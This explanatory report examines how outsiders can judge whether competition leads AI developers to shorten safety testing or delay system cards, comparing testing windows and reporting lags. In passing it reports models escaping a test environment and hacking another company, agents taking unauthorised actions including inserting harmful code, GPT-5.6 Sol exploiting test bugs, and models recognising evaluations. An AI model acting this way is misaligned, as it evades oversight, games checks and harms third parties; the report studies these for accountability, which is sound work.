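# How outsiders can tell whether competition is making AI developers cut corners on safety

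## What counts as race-driven corner-cutting, and what outsiders can see of it

A few companies build the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI, along with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. They compete for many of the same customers, and critics say this race leads them to cut corners on safety by testing models for less time, publishing safety reports late and neglecting safety staff. Most safety work happens inside the companies, so outsiders can rarely check this claim directly and look for indirect signs instead.

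In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the company's first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level under its own safety rules. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that those rules require at that level, and OpenAI denied it (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

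Anyone who calls a case race-driven corner-cutting has to prove that safety work fell short of a standard, that competition caused the shortfall, and that the shortfall mattered for risk.

The two sides disagreed about the standard for judging a shortfall. OpenAI said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for extended periods. It also conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

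Nolan describes the model as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding. That is a motive, but not evidence of what OpenAI would have done if its rivals had been slower. Competition might well reduce safety work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes developers who respond to a rival's announcement with a release of their own and cut planned evaluations short. In most formal models of races, competition also reduces safety work, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who lagged chose the unsafe option more readily. Competition might also protect safety work, because customers pay for reliability, courts can award damages, and an accident could ruin a developer's reputation. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, predicts that developers will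 want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident.

The claim about risk turns on what the model could actually do. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, but it relied on proxy tests and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to think about what weak testing costs. They place danger on a single scale, on which a model's true level is *y*ₜ, and let *r*(*u*) stand for the sensitivity of the tests at each level *u*. They assume that tests never find danger that is absent, so testers can only underestimate. If the model has passed a danger threshold *y*\*, the probability that the tests miss the crossing is

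exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

If the sensitivity *k* is constant, this becomes exp(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)). In an invented example where the model is one unit past the threshold, tests with *k* = 2 miss the crossing about 14% of the time, and tests with *k* = 1 miss it about 37% of the time. If the model is below the threshold, there is no crossing to miss, so weak testing does no harm that time. But the developer needs good tests to know which side of the threshold the model is on.

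Public accusations tend to combine claims about a safety shortfall, its cause and the resulting harm. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta makes all three claims, but they are allegations in a new lawsuit. The cause he alleges is also not quite competition, since a company without rivals can want to grow fast too.

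### Three standards, three verdicts

A developer cuts corners when it does less safety work before a decision than its own stated standard, or a stated outside standard, calls for. The corner-cutting is race-driven if the shortfall would have been smaller without rivals' actual or expected progress.

The developer's own standard is usually its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy, none of them Chinese. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and nine specify when evaluations are due. A company without a framework can't be judged by this standard. A framework also need not be demanding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish one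 and comply with it, but Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project says "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

A published norm avoids that problem. The most detailed example is the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a "minimum standard of practice". According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers who sign the code must have independent external evaluators assess their models, unless they have already shown a model to be comparably safe or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

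Critics also compare a release with the developer's past practice, which spares them from interpreting a policy. Whether they use past practice or policy as the baseline matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer gave Model A six weeks of testing, including two weeks by an outside evaluator. Its successor, Model B, gets two weeks of automated tests inside the company. No result comes near a danger threshold, and Model B goes on sale. The developer's framework requires automated tests before every release and expert testing only when results approach a threshold. It leaves outside help optional, much like OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which the company "may" seek input from external experts.

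| Standard | What it calls for | What Model B got | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | Automated tests; expert testing near a threshold | Automated tests, no result near a threshold | Met |
| Published norm (EU Code) | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | No external evaluators | Fell short, unless an exception applies |
| Past practice (Model A) | Six weeks, two of them with an outside evaluator | Two weeks, all internal | Less than before |

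Small changes to the example would change the verdicts. If Model B is a reduced version of Model A with the same safeguards, the exception for comparably safe models probably covers it and the developer has met the norm. If one automated test had come close to a threshold, the developer would have broken its own framework by stopping there. Past practice is the weakest of these yardsticks, because a developer that never promised to repeat six weeks of testing breaks no stated standard by doing less. A drop from past practice is therefore a reason to look closer, but it is corner-cutting only if the developer had presented the earlier practice as its standard.

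### What resembles corner-cutting

Developers have automated much of their testing, and two weeks of automated evaluations may cover more than six weeks of manual work. An outsider therefore can't tell from testing time alone whether Model B got less scrutiny than Model A. They would also need to know which tests the developer ran and how hard it tried to draw out each model's full abilities.

Some releases also need little testing. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* describes a developer that trains a large model and two smaller ones together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer can show that the largest is safe and puts similar safeguards on the others, it has few additional steps to take for the smaller models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) likewise allows less advanced methods where they can "conclusively" rule out systemic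 risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. Testing the smaller models only briefly can therefore be legitimate, but outsiders may not have the evidence about the larger model that would justify it.

Incompetence is harder to distinguish from race-driven corner-cutting. A developer may plan the right tests, give them enough time and still configure them badly. The result can be as dangerous as a skipped test, but competition did not necessarily cause it. In his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of choosing to test dangerous models in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment", but outsiders cannot easily tell whether engineers built such an environment in a hurry or took care and still got it wrong.

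Secrecy causes the most confusion, because outsiders cannot tell from a missing report whether a developer withheld a test result or never ran the test. OpenAI's governance framework, published in May 2026, sorts risks into tiers in areas including cyber offence and loss of control, which covers models that humans cannot reliably direct or shut down. Forlini reports that by September OpenAI had released three models, most recently GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. For cyber offence this looks like a gap in reporting, since OpenAI had tested Astra under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated it "critical", the highest level. According to the Midas Project, that policy contains no loss-of-control assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI tested for loss of control without publishing the results or did not test for it.

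OpenAI says that it is "confident" it has complied with the law. Its framework does leave it some discretion, because OpenAI undertakes to estimate risks by tier only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Competition can also directly produce secrecy, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns racing is likely to promote. A developer might then publish less because of its rivals while testing as much as ever.

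### From training to system card

Training is almost invisible from outside. The developer adjusts the model over weeks or months on large clusters of chips, saving copies of it along the way, called checkpoints. Outsiders usually learn about an upcoming model from a leak or the company's own announcement.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without public release, can begin well before launch and carries its own risks. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but exempts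 those summaries from public-records requests. Outsiders see more only if the developer allows it. In March 2026, for instance, METR published the findings of a staff member who had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

Testing overlaps with both of these stages. Developers run evaluations, which measure whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, and they use red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the model's safeguards. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of this still takes place within the companies. External evaluators do some of it: METR, an American nonprofit; Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in models; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government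 body. These evaluators may receive a checkpoint that differs from the version the public later gets. The testing window is the time between a tester's first access and the end of testing, or the release.

Outsiders mostly learn about these tests afterwards. The list in METR's *Featured Research* shows whether a developer took part. It marks the evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, as a partnership, and that of DeepSeek-R1, from March 2025, as having no company involvement. Partnership gives evaluators access, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses non-public information. If an evaluator publishes nothing, it may have found nothing, had no access, or been unable to publish.

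Outsiders cannot see how the release decision is made. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public learns what staff thought at this stage only if someone talks or internal messages become public. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), for example, draws on emails in which employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

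The launch, by contrast, is public, and its date is among the best-recorded in the sequence. The developer should publish a system card (some companies call it a model card) at the same time, reporting the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The reporting lag is the number of days between the model's public availability and the card's publication. SB 53 requires a lag of zero for the largest developers' new frontier models. Before or at launch, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. In Europe, signatories of the Code must also submit a report on risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, before placing a model on the market, as BCLP notes in *The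 EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The regulator may therefore know about testing that is not visible to readers of the system card.

### What makes a signal good

Because so much of the process is hidden, outsiders depend on signals, which are observations that are more likely if corner-cutting occurred than if it did not. A confounder is a cause other than race-driven corner-cutting that can produce the same signal, such as the efficient or low-risk release above.

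A good signal tracks corner-cutting itself. The safety share, the part of a developer's money, computing power or staff that goes to safety work, measures general effort, and a developer with a generous safety budget can still skip a test on a particular model. Outsiders must also measure the signal the same way each time. If an evaluator gets access to a model on 1 June and finishes on 10 June, and the developer releases the model on 20 June, the testing window is nine days if counted to the end of testing and nineteen if counted to release. Using different end points for two models could show a decline that didn't happen.

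Measures also differ in how easily a developer can fake them. A launch date is hard to misstate because customers see the product appear, but a developer can easily write in a system card that testing was extensive. Brundage and colleagues observe that without credible audits, less cautious companies can make much the same claims as responsible ones at lower expense. Even a sound measure can become less reliable once people watch it. For example, a developer that wanted a longer testing window on paper could give evaluators an early checkpoint weeks ahead and the final model on the last day.

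The remaining test is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a signal is if corner-cutting occurred than if it did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers cut corners on 20 of 100 releases. They publish the system card late for 60% of those releases, and for 30% of the other 80 because of ordinary delays. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 30, or 2. That makes 12 late cards with corner-cutting and 24 without, so a late card raises the probability of corner-cutting from 20% to about 33% (12 of 36). If ordinary delays affected only 10% of the other releases, the ratio would be 6 and a late card would raise the probability to 60%.

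No register of releases records the true percentages, so outsiders must estimate them from what they know about the confounders. The ratio in the example also concerns only whether there was a shortfall. To connect a late card with competition, an outsider would have to estimate how much more often corner-cutting developers publish late when competition drove the shortfall than when something else did.

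## How long models are tested before release

Most published testing times for recent AI models range from a few days to about three weeks, but press reports and system cards mix four different measures. Calendar time is the period from a tester's first access to the launch. Active testing time includes only the days on which testers worked on the model. Person-hours are the total hours they worked, so ten people can do more in a week than two people can in a month. Time with the final checkpoint is how long testers had the version that the public later received.

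These durations can differ widely. METR says its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, took two weeks. According to its dated log, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the later checkpoint would count as the final one. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the finished report 19 November.

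METR had fifteen days between first access and publication. It sent OpenAI its preliminary report ten days after first access and after seven days with the final checkpoint. The published results, except those for the early checkpoint, date from after the bug notice. METR therefore had at most a week to produce them, including only two days before it sent the preliminary report.

Person-hours are harder to find. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi, a blogger who reviews system cards, writes that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) seems to have had only ten hours of manual testing on GPT-5.3-Codex. That could be one long day for a single tester or an afternoon for three, so readers can't tell how many days the testing took. Nor can they work out the hours of testing from most published windows.

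### The recorded windows

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects published figures on how long models were tested before release. Chen used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, for the research, then spot-checked and corrected the results. He asks readers who need verified information to consult the original sources. He includes only models for which someone published at least an approximate testing duration, and he warns that these may not represent the industry.

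The entries below for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max match the original documents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and METR's report, respectively. The last two rows are not from Chen's list. One uses METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other uses *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relayed a Financial Times report about Claude Mythos 5.1. The remaining rows rely on Chen's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports.

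| Model | Evaluator | Published window | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work that METR reported |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | The evaluation work |
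| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | The evaluation; first access came four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | First access to launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | The whole evaluation, across two checkpoints |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Testing of an early snapshot |
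| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Biology tests on two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | METR had the final checkpoint |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | Anthropic declined access before release |

Differences of a day or two in testing time mean little, because the figures don't all count days the same way. METR's six days with o1-preview ran from 3 to 9 September, and SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 ran from 2 to 9 April. SecureBio's figure includes the starting day and METR's doesn't, so the two periods differ by one day, not two, when counted the same way. The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three working weeks contain fifteen working days, but neither OpenAI nor METR specified whether it meant working days or calendar days.

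Testers may also spend only part of an access window testing. According to a passage that Chen quotes, CAISI, the American government's counterpart to UK AISI, had "a one-week window" for Opus 4.5 that included at least two or three days of red-teaming. It is unclear how much of the week CAISI spent on other tests.

Comparisons of testing time are fairest when the evaluator and developer stay the same. METR's time to test OpenAI models grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time to test Anthropic models fell from about a week for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6 and none for Mythos 5.1. The decline wasn't steady, though, because UK AISI did test Mythos 5, the immediate predecessor of Mythos 5.1. With so few cases, one unusual release can create or erase an apparent trend.

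The dates of evaluators' reports don't show how long a model was tested before release. METR lists its report on GPT-4o under 7 August 2024, nearly three months after OpenAI launched the model on 13 May. Readers also can't tell from the date of METR's report on Claude Opus 5.5 when METR first had access to the model or how long it worked on the evaluation.

### The Financial Times report

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough tests and fewer resources. The cuts affected both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.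 One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

The sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

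Chen's figures partly support this account. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5, both released before the article appeared, so "days" is accurate for at least one outside group. It is less accurate for o3, the model OpenAI was about to release, which METR worked on for at least fifteen days. The newspaper's sources may have been describing other teams, whose testing times nobody has published.

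The comparison with GPT-4 is much weaker. OpenAI never stated how long GPT-4's testers had access. According to the system card passage that Chen quotes, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. "Six months" could therefore describe the whole testing programme, and an individual tester might have had the model for much less time. The one week for GPT-4.5 is a single evaluator's access, so the two figures may measure different things.

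GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a closer comparison for the GPT-4 figure. Its outside red-teamers worked with various snapshots from early March, so their programme ran for about two and a half months before launch. Chen infers this from the dates and cautions that OpenAI did not state how long any individual had access. If six months is right for GPT-4, testing programmes had already shrunk by more than half before the events the newspaper described. METR's window then tripled between o1-preview and GPT-5. The Financial Times was probably right that some testers had only days, but outsiders can't confirm from the public record how far testing time fell.

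The newspaper's account of misuse testing bears more directly on corner-cutting. OpenAI had committed to testing specially adapted versions of its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. This requires custom datasets, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and outside experts. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

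OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. This doesn't address the complaint, which is about OpenAI's own commitment. Leaving out such a test would be a shortfall no matter how many weeks the testers had.

A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim, although evaluators sometimes can. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and, according to Anthropic, later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

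### How long would be enough

Two published norms use a figure of 20 business days, or four calendar weeks. The EU Code of Practice, as quoted by Chen, calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, says more narrowly that evaluators "often" need that long for "substantially novel systems". Both allow exceptions, so a shorter window does not by itself breach either.

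In the United States, an order of 2 June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of voluntary government access. Unlike the 20-day minimum, this is a maximum, so a developer can grant a week or no access without breaking any rule.

None of the windows in the table clearly reaches 20 business days, though GPT-5's comes closest. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, 17 business days later counting both dates. The total is exactly 20 if the count runs to the day before the launch on 7 August, but Chen could not establish whether METR kept its access until then. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the norm. The older windows in the table predate both norms, so they show what was customary and can't count as violations.

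According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators with one to three weeks can prompt the model, try familiar attacks and run public benchmarks, which often uncovers only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software that lets a model act on its own, or repeat runs that failed. With 20 business days or more, they can do these things and sample enough answers for reliable statistics.

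With more time to test a model, evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. They are also less likely to overstate one, because they can check surprising results.

Longer access means that the developer's staff must supervise the evaluators for longer, and it may delay the launch. The model may also change so much over four weeks that the evaluators' results apply to a version nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues add that richer access can partly make up for a short window. For example, if evaluators can see the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, they need fewer samples for a precise estimate. But evaluators also need time to use richer access, so giving them a large folder of documents on the last day can't make up for losing three weeks.

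A simple model puts numbers on the loss. Suppose that a model has one serious flaw and that testers are equally likely to find it on each working day, provided they have not found it yet. If the detection rate is λ per day, the probability of finding the flaw within *T* days is

1 − exp(−λ*T*).

The probability of missing a flaw after t days of testing can be modeled as exp(−λt), the same form that Bova, Di Stefano and Han use for missed danger thresholds, with time in place of distance past the threshold. If, purely for illustration, 20 days of testing find the flaw with 80% probability, then exp(−20λ) = 0.2 and λ ≈ 0.08. Seven days would then find the flaw with probability 1 − 0.2^(7/20), or about 43%, and three days with probability of about 21%.

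If the developer admits twice as many testers, and they work independently at the same speed, λ doubles. Seven days then give 1 − 0.2^(14/20), or about 68%. An outsider who knows only that testing took seven days can't tell the 43% case from the 68% case. Charnock and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the number of staff stays the same, so that more days always mean more expert hours.

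The example's weak point is its assumption of a constant discovery rate, because evaluators spend part of any testing window getting their tools to work with a new model. If setup takes the first three days and a 20-day test still has an 80% chance of finding the flaw, a seven-day test has only about a 32% chance and a three-day test has none. Doubling the number of testers raises the seven-day chance to about 53%, assuming extra people do not shorten setup.

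Testers find obvious flaws within hours and subtle ones more slowly, so the rate of discovery falls over the testing period. In a short period, they therefore catch more of the obvious flaws than the example suggests, and fewer of the subtle ones. Two teams that run the same standard tests may find the same flaws.

More days of the same testing achieve little when the test doesn't work on the model. METR ran into this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software.

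When METR counted these attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours, and when it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It had good access in other respects, since OpenAI had supplied the final checkpoint and the model's raw written reasoning. METR also warned that a conventional evaluation before release can't establish whether later models have merely learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

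### Other reasons for a short window

Automation can speed up a developer's existing tests, which supports OpenAI's defence. For its audit of Opus 4.6's behaviour, Anthropic had an AI model conduct and score about 2,400 investigations for each model it compared. A team of people would need far longer. Automation helps less with designing new tests, which Charnock and colleagues say short testing windows leave too little time for.

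Haste can also weaken automated testing. Anthropic discloses in the same system card that its staff used Opus 4.6 to debug its own testing infrastructure, analyse results and fix issues "under time pressure". A misaligned model could in principle use this role to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but warned that while timelines remain compressed, teams may accept code they don't fully understand. A developer's own admission is better evidence of hurried work than the number of days spent testing, but Anthropic did not name rivals as the source of the pressure.

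A short testing period may also suit a small update. Two weeks may have been as adequate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the three weeks METR had spent evaluating GPT-5 three months earlier. METR judged the new model a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5, so it could reuse much of its earlier analysis and mainly needed to check that the new model had not broken the trend. The measured time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 2 hours 40 minutes, as METR would have expected from past progress.

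But reused results go out of date. METR projected the trend only six months ahead and warned that a breakthrough could invalidate the projection. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified, including one that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. An evaluator that relies on earlier work can finish sooner, but its conclusion depends on the assumption that little has changed.

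Testing may be short because the evaluator lacks time or staff. METR says on its website that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. Its capacity therefore doesn't grow just because a developer wants more testing. A small team with several models to assess might spend a week on each even if every developer offered a month. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from developers allowing only a week unless the evaluator disclosed how much time it had been offered.

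Another problem is that some testing windows are never published. A developer might keep quiet about a very short window because it looks bad, or an evaluator might have a month and not think to mention it. Readers can't tell from Chen's list which happens more often, so an average of its entries would be a poor guide to the industry. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol specifies which versions of the model OpenAI supplied, so readers know more about the quality of the access than they do for most models in the table, but the post omits how long the testing took.

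The most important confounder is testing inside the company, which outsiders can't see and which may differ greatly from the access they are given. UK AISI had Opus 4.6 for three working days, but Anthropic ran its own evaluations throughout training, on multiple snapshots, including versions without safety training. Anthropic calls the safety evaluation its most comprehensive so far. The three days therefore greatly understate how much testing Opus 4.6 received. Another developer could give outsiders a month and do little testing itself. The length of outside access mainly measures how much independent checking a developer allowed before launch, which matters because only independent testers can correct the developer's mistakes before release.

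Mythos 5.1 is an extreme case because UK AISI had no time to test it before release. Ticong reports that this caused concern in the British government, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times. She notes that a later review can still uncover problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. Earlier cooperation had led to such changes, when findings from government researchers helped Anthropic improve its defences.

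Anthropic may have refused out of caution about the tests themselves rather than to save time. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into real open-source software. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the provider's cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment.

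Access to Mythos 5.1 was also restricted to selected American organisations, but this is a less convincing explanation for the refusal, because UK AISI tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. Neither side has publicly explained the difference. The refusal shows that UK AISI did no testing before release, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic was in a hurry.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Several of these problems do not arise when an evaluator itself says that it could not finish testing. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. The launch came twelve days after Apollo first had access, a longer period than METR had with o1-preview, although Chen notes that Apollo has indicated its real testing window was shorter.

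Apollo looked for misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend. It found no egregious cases in preliminary tests. But the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo concluded that learning much more would require substantial further experiments. It expected these to take "a significant amount of time", so it gave no formal assessment. The summary that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's system card states that its testing is not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

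Before the same launch, UK AISI had enough time to test the same model on a narrower question, whether it would sabotage AI safety research. Using an existing set of tasks, it found no instances of sabotage in three working days. The model refused to help with such research 26% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI cautioned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. The blogger thezvi argues that three days is only enough for limited automated tests, which is roughly what a ready-made set of tasks makes possible.

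How much time an evaluator needs therefore depends on what it is testing. Three days were enough for UK AISI to run tests it already had, but Apollo could not develop the tests it needed even in a longer calendar period. Apollo's decision to stop where it did is better evidence of too little time than any number in the table, because an evaluator with ample time would have had much less reason to stop there.

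The episode shows that Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 while Apollo, one of its chosen evaluators, still had an important question open and expected to need considerably longer to answer it. This does not prove that Anthropic cut corners. The system card does not record whether Apollo asked for an extension or whether Anthropic refused one, and Anthropic wrote that it remained interested in further testing with Apollo. It is also uncertain whether 20 business days would have been enough, since researchers have no settled method for testing a model that can tell when it is being tested.

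## When safety reports appear and what they contain

Outsiders know about Apollo's unfinished tests because Anthropic described them in its system card for Opus 4.6. If a developer publishes the card weeks after launch, people use the model in the meantime without knowing what the developer tested. The reporting lag is the number of days between launch and the card's publication. Calculating it takes only two dates, but companies and critics can disagree about both because developers release models in stages and publish several documents about each one.

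### Which release and which report

A developer may first offer a model as a preview or to selected customers, and declare it generally available later. The release date also depends on who is selling the model. SpaceXAI (called xAI until SpaceX bought it in 2026) placed Grok 4.6 on the EU market on 12 August 2026, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* lists a release date of 21 August for the same model on Google's cloud service. A card published on 15 August would therefore appear three days after release by SpaceXAI's date, but six days before release by Google's.

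The lag between a model's launch and its safety report can also depend on whether it is counted from the US or the EU launch. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, of which 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the models that arrived late, the lag is shorter when counted from the EU launch.

When the lag between a model's release and its safety report is used as a measure of safety, the most defensible starting point is the first day any member of the public could use the model, because public exposure to its risks begins then. It is harder to decide whether to count from the day a few vetted companies get access, and an outsider who does so should also give the lag from general release.

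The end date is just as uncertain, because a developer may divide its safety findings among several documents. Google DeepMind puts full evaluation results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from four developers and found that Google's safety case for Gemini 3 Pro was spread over a model card, a risk report and a supplement on methods. Samadi considers the three together a more serious case than the card alone.

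Developers also revise their reports. The first version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, includes a test called CyberGym, in which a model tries to reproduce and exploit known software vulnerabilities. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.0% because it refused the tasks. Six days later, SpaceXAI issued a revision that used figures from other developers' system cards, choosing results measured without safeguards where available. Opus 4.8 now had 78.1%, and Grok 4.5 had dropped from first of three models to third of six.

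The revision also contains what looks like a copying error. Grok 4.5's score on a test of multi-step web searching fell from 85.3% to 38.4%, the same as its score on an unrelated database test on the previous page. It is better to measure the lag up to the first document with safety results for that particular model, because measuring to the latest version would lengthen the lag every time a developer fixes something. Logging the revisions separately ensures that outsiders don't miss the corrections.

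### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled it "experimental", and advertised it as well ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks. It published no safety results that day. A model card followed 22 days later, on 16 April. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives the card's length as six pages. TIME gives it as eight, with only a brief section on safety tests.

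On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations. It concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. A longer report appeared in late June.

The lag is 22 days to the card, 34 days to the first detailed results and about three months to the longer report. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google released an essentially identical version, labelled "preview", on the same day as the card. Counted from that release, the lag to the card is zero.

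Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that there was no card because the release was experimental. She said Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback, and publishes a card at the production launch. She added that Google had already run safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that a spokesperson also said Google had run safety tests and described the card as "forthcoming".

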